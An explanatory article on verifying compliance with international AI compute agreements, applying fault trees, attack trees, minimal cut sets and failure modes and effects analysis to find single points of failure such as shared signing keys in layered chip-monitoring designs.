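# Attack trees and dependency mapping for finding single points of failure in AI verification designs

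## AI compute verification and what a single point of failure is

AI compute verification means checking what a state or company does with its large stocks of AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run AI models. Researchers have proposed it mainly for international agreements to limit AI development, where each rival state would want evidence that the others were complying. Nobody has yet built a complete system. Published designs usually combine several kinds of check, including security features in the chips, monitoring devices in data centres, inspections and human informants, so that a state that gets past one check still has to get past the others.

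The stack works only if its parts can fail separately. If two checks rely on the same cryptographic key, chip supplier or official, one breach can defeat both. Safety and security engineers use diagrams to find such shared dependencies before anyone builds the system. A fault tree or attack tree starts from an unwanted outcome and breaks it down into the failures or attacker actions that would produce it. A dependency map records what each part of a design relies on.

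### Why states would want to check

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into three components: the rules, the institutions that settle disputes and penalise violations, and the technical mechanisms that check and enforce compliance. One way to enforce the rules is to set a compute threshold, an amount of calculation above which a violation becomes possible. Drafters can express it as total operations (FLOP) or as operations per second (FLOP/s). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses such thresholds. It proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of AI training and track AI chips to check that members respect the cap.

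States may refuse such limits if they cannot tell whether others observe them, because one-sided restraint could leave them at a strategic disadvantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, starts from this problem and gives the fullest description so far of how the checks might fit together. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Verification changes the game by giving each side reliable information about the other's conduct. As a precedent, the paper cites new approaches to verifying missiles at the end of the Cold War, which widened the options for arms control and eventually made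 the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 possible.

Most proposals check chips because chips are physical objects. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electrical power has too many other uses to indicate AI work. Baker and colleagues consider only large-scale activity, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. This limit spares small users from intrusion, but the checks may miss a dangerous model running on a few machines.

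### The prover and the verifier

The prover is the party whose computing is under scrutiny, and the verifier is the party that checks the prover's claims. Baker and colleagues take both terms from computer security. A government can be the prover on behalf of the companies in its territory. The verifier can be a rival government or a third body, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is for nuclear materials. Harack and colleagues point out that in an agreement between equals, each state may have to be prover and verifier at once. The prover first declares, in confidential reports, which large clusters of chips it owns and what it ran on them. The verifier then tests whether these declarations are correct and complete.

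Neither side has good reason to trust the other's equipment. The prover's chips sit in the prover's own buildings, and they may come from designers and factories that the verifier also distrusts. Even chips from reputable firms have had security failures. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student with a laptop who broke a certified Intel security module in 2020, and 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in the corresponding security technologies of Intel and AMD. Manufacturers typically cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

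The prover has the opposite worry, that a monitoring device from the verifier could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. The device would sit next to some of the prover's most valuable secrets, including model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training methods. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, in which a state believes that the same openness that would demonstrate its compliance will make it less secure.

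Baker and colleagues suggest devices that both sides vet. Every party would use the same simple, open design. The prover would scan the devices, take a random sample apart and restrict what they can transmit, while the verifier would rely on suppliers it trusts and on enclosures that show signs of tampering. For heavier analysis, they propose a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the verifier supplies and operates inside a perimeter that the prover controls. Large amounts of data could enter the cluster, but only a small result, such as "compliant" or "not compliant", could leave. Baker and colleagues concede that these measures would be challenging, and each adds people, suppliers and procedures on which the result depends.

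### Four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four claims to establish:

- 1A: the declared uses of computing are accurate, so that the prover really did the training or other work it reported.
- 1B: the declared uses comply with the rules. An honest declaration can still describe a forbidden activity.
- 2A: the known clusters have no large hidden uses.
- 2B: there are no hidden clusters.

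If all four claims hold, they rule out a hidden large-scale violation, with one small gap: modest violations under different headings could combine into a large one. The working paper proposes closing this gap with a safety margin, for instance by halving the threshold for each subgoal.

A prover who wants to cheat will choose the subgoal that the verifier is least likely to detect, so the regime as a whole detects violations only about as well as it detects that subgoal. Suppose the verifier would catch a false declaration, a forbidden use or a hidden use of a known cluster 95 per cent of the time, but would find a hidden cluster only 40 per cent of the time. The regime then has roughly a 40 per cent chance of catching a careful violator, and better chips in the known clusters would not raise that chance.

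### Six layers

In the working paper, a verification layer is a set of similar mechanisms, one for each subgoal, so a complete layer could do all the verification without the other layers. Baker and colleagues describe six such layers.

With on-chip security features, the prover's own chips produce the evidence. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which can then sign certificates recording which code and data produced a given model. Confidential Computing lets a verifier run an agreed test on encrypted material without seeing it, and the UK AI Security Institute has used versions of it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. This layer gives the most direct view of what a chip computes. However, the same chip does the work and produces the evidence about it, and commercial pressure favours speed over security. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of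 AI Compute* (2026), the protected execution environments in AI chips still need research and development before they are fit for governance.

Network taps are separate devices that copy or fingerprint the data passing between chips, servers or racks. Analysts compare a sample of that traffic with what the declared work should have produced. A related proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), places a secured processor beside the AI chip to check compliance with agreed rules. The most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware close to the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes avoiding that redesign by tapping the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, but the design is so far only schematic.

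Analog sensors record physical quantities such as power draw and temperature. The verifier uses these readings to estimate how much computing took place and checks whether the declared work accounts for it. Sensors cannot show what the work was, so this layer also has trusted computers re-run random segments of the declared training to see whether the results match. The sensor-based estimates are imprecise. Narrowing their error bars might require one sensor per chip, or millions of sensors in total. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

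The remaining three layers rely on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees a protected and regular way to report violations to the verifier. Interviewers would look for inconsistencies between the accounts of staff who are trying to conceal something. National intelligence agencies could use informants, intercepted signals and cyber operations without the prover's cooperation. All three layers depend on a large workforce. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A violator could involve only a few well-vetted people, and automation of AI engineering may reduce that number further.

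| Layer | 1A: declarations accurate | 1B: declared uses comply | 2A: no hidden use of known clusters | 2B: no hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip features | Signed workload certificates | Tests run on the chips | Signed workload certificates | Chips that refuse non-compliant work |
| Network taps | Traffic analysis | Tests on separate trusted chips | Traffic analysis | Tracking chips from factory to destruction, or locked servers |
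| Analog sensors | Re-running samples of the work | Tests on separate trusted chips | Accounting for power and other readings | Tracking chips from factory to destruction, or locked servers |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from staff | Reports from staff | Reports from staff | Reports from staff |
| Interviews | Questioning of staff | Questioning of staff | Questioning of staff | Questioning of staff |
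| National intelligence | Intelligence collection | Intelligence collection | Intelligence collection | Intelligence collection |

Baker and colleagues call the six layers "largely independent" and expect "substantial redundancy" from them. They base this judgement of the designs on the literature, 18 expert interviews and their own attempts to defeat each mechanism on paper. Dependency mapping would be needed to check whether the layers are in fact independent. In the working paper, which had not gone through formal peer review, the researchers also caution that "many of these technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested". They expect violators to be able to get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress, and think states could set up the personnel layers soonest.

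Some testing has started since. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines network taps with recomputation on a single rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The article also reports that the start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers that a government-funded red team (a group whose job is to attack the system) tries to defeat, with a commitment to publish negative findings. Both accounts come from the firms themselves, and Amodo's single rack is much smaller than a data centre.

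### Single points of failure

A shop's burglar alarm might have a camera, a motion detector and a door contact, any one of which is enough to alert the owner. These detectors are redundant, meaning that if one fails, the others can still raise the alarm. But all three send their alerts through the same router, so if it fails, a burglary goes unnoticed however well the detectors work. The router is a single point of failure, an element whose failure or compromise is enough to cause the unwanted outcome.

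Suppose too that the installer gave all three detectors the same password. An intruder who obtained a leaked copy could switch them all off. Engineers call such a leak a common cause, because it disables several protections at once. A common cause does not always disable every protection. If the door contact had its own password, the leak would disable only the other two detectors.

The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim "nobody came in last night", it includes the software in the detectors, the router and the app on the owner's phone, but not the till. A smaller trusted computing base leaves less to inspect, which is one reason Baker and colleagues want monitoring devices to be as simple as possible.

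A shared dependency can make a layered verification system much less reliable, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. If each of six layers would miss a given violation one time in five, and the misses were independent, all six would miss it together once in 15,625 cases. But if all six reported to one office, where a corrupt official would suppress the findings one time in twenty, the chance of a missed violation would rise to about 5 per cent. A seventh layer reporting to the same office would hardly change it.

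### Four unwanted outcomes

An element can be a single point of failure for one outcome and harmless for another, so an analyst has to choose the outcome before drawing anything. In the shop, no single detector is critical to preventing an unnoticed burglary, but every detector is critical to preventing a false alarm that brings the police, since any of them can raise one. Four outcomes matter for AI verification.

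Most designs aim to prevent missed violations, in which the prover breaks the rules but the verifier concludes that it has complied.

The prover's secrets can leak even when the prover is fully compliant. One compromised tap or one dishonest operator in a trusted cluster may be enough to cause a leak, and the other five layers do not protect against this. Adding monitoring equipment gives a thief more places to attack.

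A false accusation occurs when the verifier mistakes an innocent discrepancy for a breach. Power readings have margins of error, and the verifier cannot always tell a small violation from statistical noise in a random sample. Baker and colleagues therefore propose escalating responses to ambiguous findings, such as a request for clarification, a focused investigation, or a temporary pause of the cluster.

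Loss of monitoring occurs when evidence stops arriving because of a broken device, a revoked key or a political decision. Unlike a missed violation, it is apparent to the verifier. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) gives a diplomatic example from 2023, when Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building accord, provides for. A verifier could treat missing evidence as a sign of guilt, as nuclear inspectors may when a state refuses to cooperate, but it would then falsely accuse an honest prover whose equipment was faulty.

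Measures that reduce missed violations can increase false alarms, and vice versa. If each of six layers raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of inspection periods, independently of the others, the verifier will face at least one false alarm in nearly 6 per cent of periods. It could act only when two layers agree, but in a design with just two layers, that rule would make each layer a single point of failure for missed violations.

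### Where matters stand in late 2026

The United States and China have published no agreement to check each other's computing. In September 2026 they agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks notes that neither has a verification mechanism. The channel was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). After presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Research is further along than diplomacy, and *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets out approaches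 that the two countries might pursue together, describing the mechanisms as varying in maturity. Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified when they wrote, but could be after five years of serious effort.

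## Fault trees, attack trees and minimal cut sets

Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman, a US nuclear missile. Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns with developing it for the US Air Force, which wanted to know, before any accident happened, how likely the equipment was to launch a missile without an order. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* called for seven contractors to draw trees for the equipment they each supplied, and for an integrating contractor to join these into trees for the whole weapon system.

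The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began teaching fault tree analysis to its staff and contractors in 1975, and Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) turned the course into a textbook, *Fault Tree Handbook*. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes their book as the leading technical source on the subject. NASA had relied on component-by-component failure tables and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Fault tree analysis now has an international standard, IEC 61025, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* lists finding single points of failure among the method's uses.

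### Gates and cut sets

To build a tree, an analyst writes down the unwanted outcome, called the top event, and asks what could directly cause it. The analyst joins the causes to the event with a symbol called a gate, using an OR gate if any one cause is enough and an AND gate if all of them must occur. The analyst then does the same for each cause, stopping at basic events, which the tree does not break down further.

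Vesely and colleagues illustrate this with the water supply to a reactor. Two pumps stand side by side, either of which can do the job, but all the water has to pass through one valve. The reactor gets no water if the valve fails closed (C), or if pump A and pump B both fail. In the usual notation, a plus sign means "or" and a dot means "and", so the top event is

T = C + A·B

A cut set is any combination of basic events that causes the top event. It is minimal if removing any event leaves a combination that no longer causes the top event. The failure of the valve and both pumps together is a cut set, but not a minimal one, since the valve's failure alone is enough. This tree has two minimal cut sets, {C} and {A, B}. The number of events in a minimal cut set is its order, and a minimal cut set of order one is a single point of failure. To check that no single component can disable a system,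 an engineer can list the minimal cut sets and look for any of order one.

In a system this small, anyone could find the valve by looking at the plumbing, but a second example from the handbook shows how easily people miss such an element in a slightly larger system. A pump fills a tank, a pressure switch is supposed to stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer cuts the power if the switch fails. Students who draw the tree for a burst tank often go straight from the burst to the pressure switch and overlook a relay between the controls and the pump motor. If the relay's contacts stick, the pump keeps running whatever the switch and the timer do. The correct tree has five minimal cut sets, which are the relay, a defect in the tank, and three pairs that all include the pressure switch. With the failure probabilities that Vesely and colleagues assume, the relay accounts for 86 per cent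 of the chance of a burst, the tank for 14 per cent, and the three pairs, which the designer added the timer to guard against, for almost nothing.

Students avoid the mistake if they ask only for the immediate cause at each step, even when the answer seems too obvious to write down. Vesely and colleagues also conclude from the example that designers should place AND gates as near the top of the tree as possible. They cite the family car as a system that doesn't follow this principle, since many single faults will keep it from moving.

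### Three layers that share a key

The following example is invented, but its parts come from the verification layers that Baker and colleagues describe. A verifier monitors a declared cluster with a network tap, a power sensor and attestations, which are signed statements from the chips about the software they run. The top event is that the verifier misses a hidden run on the cluster, and it occurs only if all three layers fail. Each layer has a weakness of its own, which the example labels F for the chips, N for the tap and S for the sensor. All three also sign their reports with the same cryptographic key, K, and a prover who obtained it could forge any of the reports. Each layer therefore fails through K or through its own weakness:

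T = (K + F)·(K + N)·(K + S)

Drawn as a tree, this has an AND gate at the top, as the handbook recommends, and three separate branches below it. It looks like a design in which a cheating prover has to succeed three times. To find out whether that is so, the analyst has to extract the minimal cut sets. Engineers can do this by hand for small trees, and since 1972 they have had a computer program, MOCUS, that works down from the top event. The procedure keeps a list of rows, each of which is a combination of events:

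1. Write the top event as the only row.
2. Replace an AND gate with all of its inputs in the same row, which makes the row longer.
3. Replace an OR gate by copying the row once for each input and putting one input in each copy, which makes more rows.
4. When only basic events remain, strike out repeats within each row. Then delete every row that contains the whole of another row, a step called absorption.

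In the table below, X, Y and Z stand for the failures of the chip attestation, the tap and the sensor, respectively. Repeats are struck out as soon as they appear.

| Step | Rows afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | {T} |
| Replace T (AND) | {X, Y, Z} |
| Replace X (OR) | {K, Y, Z}, {F, Y, Z} |
| Replace Y (OR) | {K, Z}, {K, N, Z}, {F, K, Z}, {F, N, Z} |
| Replace Z (OR) | {K}, {K, S}, {K, N}, {K, N, S}, {F, K}, {F, K, S}, {F, N, K}, {F, N, S} |
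| Absorption | {K}, {F, N, S} |

Six of the eight rows disappear because they combine K with at least one unnecessary event. The original expression reduces to T = K + F·N·S. This has the same form as the equation for the reactor's water supply, with the shared key in place of the valve and the three weaknesses in place of the pumps.

Minimal path sets show what the verifier has to protect. A minimal path set is a smallest group of basic events whose absence guarantees that the top event will not occur. Here the minimal path sets are {K, F}, {K, N} and {K, S}. To be sure of catching the hidden run, the verifier must keep the key safe and keep at least one layer free of its own weakness. K is in every path set, so if the key is lost, the run can go undetected even when the chips, the tap and the sensor have no other weakness.

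Suppose now that each device has its own key, K₁, K₂ or K₃. The prover must defeat each layer through its key or its weakness, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, such as {K₁, N, K₃}. None of the eight contains another, so absorption removes nothing, and the tree has eight minimal cut sets, all of order three. The longer list belongs to the safer design. If every basic event has an assumed probability of 0.1 and the events are independent, the two designs compare as follows:

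- Shared key: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.1009
- Separate keys: each layer fails with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, and all three fail with probability 0.19³ ≈ 0.0069

The shared key makes a missed violation nearly fifteen times as likely. The larger figure is also more trustworthy, because it comes almost entirely from one event, whereas the smaller one depends on three failures being independent. Vesely and colleagues warn that when a tree has no single-event cut sets, hidden dependencies can make the true probability much higher than the calculated one. They remark that precision in general "is not required (and is not believed!)", and they recommend using such numbers to compare designs rather than as predictions.

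### Dependencies that the analyst did not draw

The algorithm found the shared key only because K appears in all three branches under the same name. If three teams had each drawn one branch and labeled the key K₁, K₂ and K₃, the same algorithm would have returned eight cut sets of order three and no single point of failure. This could easily happen in a verification regime, where one supplier might make the chips, another the taps and a third the sensors, each with its own documentation.

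The handbook's remedy is to label every basic event with the things it might have in common with others, such as manufacturer, location, power source, operator and maintenance crew. A program then searches the minimal cut sets for any whose events all share a label. If one firm had generated all three keys, the search would flag {K₁, K₂, K₃} as a combination that a single event at that firm could cause. An engineer still has to judge whether the danger is real, which Vesely and colleagues call the hardest and slowest part.

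A search for labels common to a whole cut set misses causes shared by only some of its members. Suppose the keys are separate, but the same factory made the tap and the sensor, and one defect, M, would disable both. The defect adds two minimal cut sets of order two, {K₁, M} and {F, M}. The search misses it because the chips come from elsewhere, so no cut set consists entirely of that factory's products. If M also has a probability of 0.1, the chance of missing the hidden run rises from 0.0069 to about 0.025. The design still has no single point of failure, but it has lost much of the benefit of its third layer.

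The number of cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of gates. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. To keep the analysis manageable, programs discard cut sets with more than a chosen number of events. This does little harm for random faults, because if each component fails one time in a thousand, a pair fails together one time in a million and a trio one time in a billion. But a single common cause can produce every failure in a long combination, and a program that has discarded that combination will not find it. The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study therefore kept only single and double failures for its main calculation, but checked longer combinations separately for common causes. An analyst of a design with six verification layers would need to do the same, since almost every route to a missed violation would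 be a long combination.

### When someone chooses the failures

Boeing's plan required its contractors to assume that failures occur at random. That is reasonable for relays, whose failures are not deliberate. A prover that intends to cheat will study the design, pick the combination of events that suits it and cause each one deliberately. Here the figure of 0.1 has no clear meaning, and multiplying three such figures is even less justified, because the three failures are parts of one plan and so are not independent.

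Security engineers adapted the diagram to this situation. Jonathan Weiss of Bell Laboratories presented threat logic trees at a US computer security conference in 1991, and *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) made the idea widely known. In Schneier's first example, the attacker's goal is to open a safe. The attacker can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so they sit under an OR. Some routes need several steps, all of them required, and those steps sit under an AND.

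Instead of a probability, the analyst can give each step a value such as its cost to the attacker, the skill or equipment it needs, or whether it is legal. The analyst then combines these values up the tree. For cost, an OR takes the value of its cheapest branch, because the attacker will choose that one, and an AND takes the sum of its branches, because the attacker has to pay for them all. In Schneier's illustration, the cheapest way into the safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, at $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, so that a sufficient bribe would cost $80,000, the attacker switches to threats, which cost $60,000.

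An attack tree needs to be paired with a description of the attacker. Organised criminals have money and will risk prison, while a bored graduate student is unlikely to bribe or blackmail anyone. A state that wanted to evade an AI agreement would have a great deal of money, so the dollar cost of an attack might be of little use to the verifier. The number of people who would have to know about the attack could be a better measure, since each of them might talk to the verifier.

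Schneier's rules can overstate the cost of cheating when layers share a dependency. In the example of three layers with one key, suppose that obtaining the key would cost the prover 30 units and exploiting each separate weakness 20. Each OR gate takes the lower cost, 20, and the AND gate adds the three results to make 60. But the prover can obtain the key once, for 30, and use it against all three layers. The calculation gives twice the true cost because it treats the key as something the prover has to obtain separately for each layer. The analyst can avoid the error by finding the minimal cut sets first and then adding up the cost of each one, which gives 30 for {K} and 60 for {F, N, S}.

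Attack trees and fault trees can treat repeated events differently. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Sjouke Mauw and Martijn Oostdijk, 2005) gives attack trees a formal semantics in which a tree is a compact way of writing a set of attacks. Each attack is a multiset, a collection in which the same action can occur more than once. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they represent the same attacks, so analysts can rearrange a tree without changing its results. Under this semantics, three occurrences of K in an attack are three actions, whereas the algebra of fault trees reduces K·K·K to K. Multisets suit an attack in which the intruder has to bribe a guard on three occasions, while fault-tree algebra suits a key that keeps working once the prover has it.

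The order of a cut set is only a rough guide to its importance, because it doesn't account for the cost of the attack. If better protection raised the cost of attacking the key from 30 to 70, the cheapest attack would be to exploit the three separate weaknesses, at a total of 60. The key would still be a single point of failure, but spending more on protecting it would not make cheating more expensive. Schneier found the same pattern in PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but an attacker who controlled the recipient's computer could read the messages without breaking the encryption.

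In 2010, Barbara Kordy, Mauw and colleagues introduced attack–defence trees, which add the defender's moves to an attack tree. A defensive measure can be attached to an attacker's step, an attack on that measure can be attached to the measure, and so on for as many rounds as the analyst wants. Schneier had already allowed for defence nodes in a 1996 patent application. In the three-layer example, the verifier might respond to the theft of the key by revoking it, which means declaring that it will no longer accept signatures made with it. The prover would then also have to stop the revocation (event R). The minimal cut sets become {K, R} and {F, N, S}, and at 0.1 per event the chance of a missed run falls from 0.1009 to about 0.011. This gain depends on different people controlling the key and its revocation. If the same official issues and revokes keys, one corrupt official can cause both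 K and R, and the design has a single point of failure again.

### One tree for each unwanted outcome

A fault tree covers only the failures that lead to its top event and that the analyst considers credible. Vesely and colleagues advise choosing the top event carefully, because one that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable and one that is too specific leaves out much of the system. The top event should state what goes wrong and when. Their examples include "automobile does not start when ignition key is turned" and "premature full-scale yield of a nuclear warhead". For arms control, analysts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory have used treaty evasion as the top event.

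Boeing planned separate analyses for a missile launching without an order and for a faulty launch, such as one with the wrong flight instructions. Schneier likewise draws separate trees for reading an encrypted message, forging a signature and altering a message, though the trees can share branches.

The need for separate trees is especially clear when the same three devices threaten the prover's secrets. Make the top event a leak of those secrets, and suppose that each device is close enough to sensitive data for its compromise to cause one. Any one of them is then sufficient. The AND gate at the top of the tree becomes an OR gate, and there are three minimal cut sets of order one. Each layer that the verifier adds to make evasion harder gives the prover another single point of failure. With the same invented figure of 0.1 for every basic event, including the compromise of each device, the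 probabilities change with the number of layers as follows:

| Layers | Missed run, separate keys | Missed run, shared key | Leak of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.109 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.0069 | 0.1009 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.1001 | 0.34 |

With separate keys, each new layer greatly lowers the probability of a missed run but raises the prover's risk of a leak. With a shared key, the risk of a leak grows just as much, but the probability of a missed run cannot fall below 0.1. Real devices would differ in how much they could reveal. A power sensor has access to much less than a network tap, so its compromise might reveal little, and an analyst could leave it out of the leak tree if it revealed nothing that mattered.

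Designers of industrial safety systems face a similar conflict between failing to shut down a plant in an emergency and shutting it down for no reason. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* mentions formulas that give separate figures for these two failures when a system acts only if a certain number of its sensors agree. If the verifier in the three-layer example limits false accusations by acting only when at least two layers raise an alarm, the prover needs to defeat only two of the three. Even with separate keys, the tree for a missed run then has twelve minimal cut sets of order two, and the probability of a miss rises from 0.0069 to about 0.095. Voting does not protect against leaks, because information that one device has already sent out cannot be recovered, even if the other two devices are honest.

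To protect the secrets, the designer has to add an AND gate to the leak tree. One way is to send all the devices' reports through a single restricted exit that the prover controls, as in the trusted cluster. A leak then requires both a compromised device and a failure of the exit. If the exit also fails with probability 0.1, the chance of a leak with three layers falls from 0.27 to about 0.027. But a blocked exit stops all three streams of evidence, so the exit becomes a single point of failure for monitoring.

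The signing key's role also differs between trees. In the tree for a missed run, it is a single point of failure. The leak tree can omit it, because a signature shows who sent a message but does not conceal its contents. The tree for false accusations includes it, because a thief could use the key to forge evidence against an honest prover. If the verifier revoked the key after such a theft, no device could report until someone installed a new one.

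### Sequence, repair and loops

An ordinary AND gate ignores the order in which events happen. In the three-layer example, a prover who disables the power sensor before the hidden run keeps the run out of the readings, but disabling it afterwards is too late because the verifier already has them. The tree treats both as the same event. A priority AND gate requires its inputs to occur in a stated sequence, but the procedure in the table above does not record sequence. Vesely and colleagues say that engineers rarely need this gate in practice, but they also describe a case from the American Civil War in which sequence mattered. General Beauregard sent three messengers with successive versions of an order, and although all of them got through, they arrived in the wrong sequence and the battle suffered.

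Repair is difficult to handle in a fault tree because analysts draw the tree as if whatever breaks stays broken, and account for repair only when they calculate probabilities. Boeing assumed that a fault lasted 48 hours if normal maintenance would catch it, and a whole maintenance period if no monitoring could detect it. For a component that engineers test at regular intervals, the handbook approximates the share of time it is out of action as half its failure rate multiplied by the interval between tests. A sensor that fails on average once in 10,000 hours would be out of action about 5 per cent of the time if inspectors tested it every 1,000 hours, and 0.5 per cent if they tested it every 100. These averages mean little if the prover knows when the sensor is broken, since it can wait for a failure and then start the hidden run.

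A tree cannot represent a loop of dependencies. Suppose the verifier trusts the network tap because a chip has attested to the tap's software, and trusts the chip's attestations because they agree with what the tap has recorded. An analyst who traces the causes of a tap failure will reach the chip and then the tap again. To finish the tree, the analyst must cut the loop by treating one device's failure as a basic event. That device will then look more fundamental, although the two depend on each other equally.

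## Failure modes and effects analysis of a monitoring device

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components of a device and works in the opposite direction from a fault tree. The analyst lists the components, asks how each could fail, and works out what would follow. The result is a table with one row for each way a component can fail.

The US armed forces set out a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and NASA's contractors were using versions of it by the early 1960s. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) requires contractors to list a system's single points of failure. It also states that FMEA had done little to improve designs, mainly because analysts worked too late and separately from the designers. Most AI monitoring devices have not been built yet, so their designers could still act on the results.

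The current international standard, IEC 60812, *Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA and FMECA)* (IEC, 2018), covers all kinds of products and processes. The car industry has its own handbook, which the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in the United States published jointly with its German counterpart, the VDA (AIAG, 2019). Before it came out, suppliers to both European and North American carmakers had to rate failures on two different sets of tables, according to VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023).

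### A table for a network tap

Suppose the component is a power supply. Its failure mode is the way it fails, such as giving no output, and the cause might be a worn capacitor. The local effect is that the device switches off, and the system effect is that evidence stops reaching the verifier. The analyst also records how anyone would currently notice the failure and what the designer should do about it.

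A network tap is a convenient example because *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (nacicankaya, 2026) describes each of its parts. A splitter diverts 5 or 10 per cent of the light in an optical fibre to the tap. A programmable chip then computes a hash of each message, a short fingerprint that would change if the message did. The chip adds the time, signs the record and sends it to the verifier. The prover keeps the messages and must produce the matching one if the verifier later challenges a hash.

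The table below is an illustration, and a full analysis would have many more rows. In this example, the tap sits on a fibre between a data centre's AI chips and its storage, and nothing else monitors that fibre.

| Item | Failure mode and possible cause | Local effect | Unwanted outcome | Existing detection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Passes too little light to the tap because of a dirty connector | Tap cannot read some of the traffic | Loss of monitoring | Tap measures the light it receives | Clean or replace parts before the light falls too low |
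| Hashing logic | Skips some messages because of a design error | Tap keeps no record of those messages | Missed violation | Prover can recompute the hashes from its own data | Send known test messages through the fibre |
| Clock | Drifts as the temperature changes | Timestamps disagree with the declared schedule | False accusation | Verifier compares timestamps with arrival times | Add a second clock and agree a margin of error |
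| Link to the verifier | Sends records at times that depend on their contents because of a design error | Timing reveals information that the hashes conceal | Leak of the prover's secrets | Prover observes the link through its own splitter | Send records in a fixed order at fixed intervals |
| Enclosure | Opens without leaving a mark because of a weak seal | Someone could alter the chip or copy its signing key | Missed violation | Cameras watch the enclosure | Use a stronger seal and inspect it regularly |
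| Power supply | Stops because of a worn component | Tap switches off while traffic continues | Loss of monitoring | Records stop arriving | Add a second supply |

Each row describes a single point of failure only within the boundary the analyst chose. In a regime with several verification layers, another layer might still catch a violation the tap missed.

Most components can fail in more than one way, so they need more than one row. If the hashing logic produced wrong hashes instead of skipping messages, an honest prover could not produce a matching message, and the verifier might accuse it of cheating. nacicankaya points out that a tap could cause this problem even when working as designed. Network messages carry headers that data centres do not usually store for long, so if the tap hashed the headers along with the contents, the prover could not reproduce the hash.

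Detection of skipped messages is less reliable than its entry suggests, because it depends on the prover reporting them. The prover can watch everything the tap sends and recompute it, which protects the prover against a tap that leaks secrets. The same check would reveal missing records, but a cheating prover would have no reason to report them. An FMEA for a verification device therefore needs to state who would notice each failure and whether that party would want the other to know.

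Working from the parts can also reveal harms that nobody chose as a top event. A splitter that diverts light to the tap leaves less for the prover's own equipment. Measurements from Meta's data centres, cited by nacicankaya, show that some links already receive much less light than others, and even a half-decibel loss would measurably increase failures. These failures are not among the four unwanted outcomes, but they would matter to a prover deciding whether to accept the taps. An active tap, which receives and forwards the traffic instead of copying it, could do more harm because the traffic would stop if the tap lost power. For a unit of 256 AI chips serving customers, the lost revenue could be about $100,000 a day.

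### Scoring the rows

A full table may have hundreds of rows, so engineers need a way to decide which to deal with first. Traditionally they give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, for severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D). A high detection score means that the failure is hard to notice before it does harm. The risk priority number is the product of the three:

RPN = S × O × D

Suppose an analyst scores the weak seal 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and the power supply 5, 5 and 4. Both have a risk priority number of 100, so the engineers would give them equal priority, although the weak seal could hide a violation indefinitely and a power supply failure would cause an outage that the verifier would notice at once.

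The scores are only ranks, so a severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. If the handbook had labelled its worst category 20 instead of 10, the categories would be in the same order, but the seal's score would rise to 200 while the power supply's stayed at 100. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective", partly because it treats ranks as quantities.

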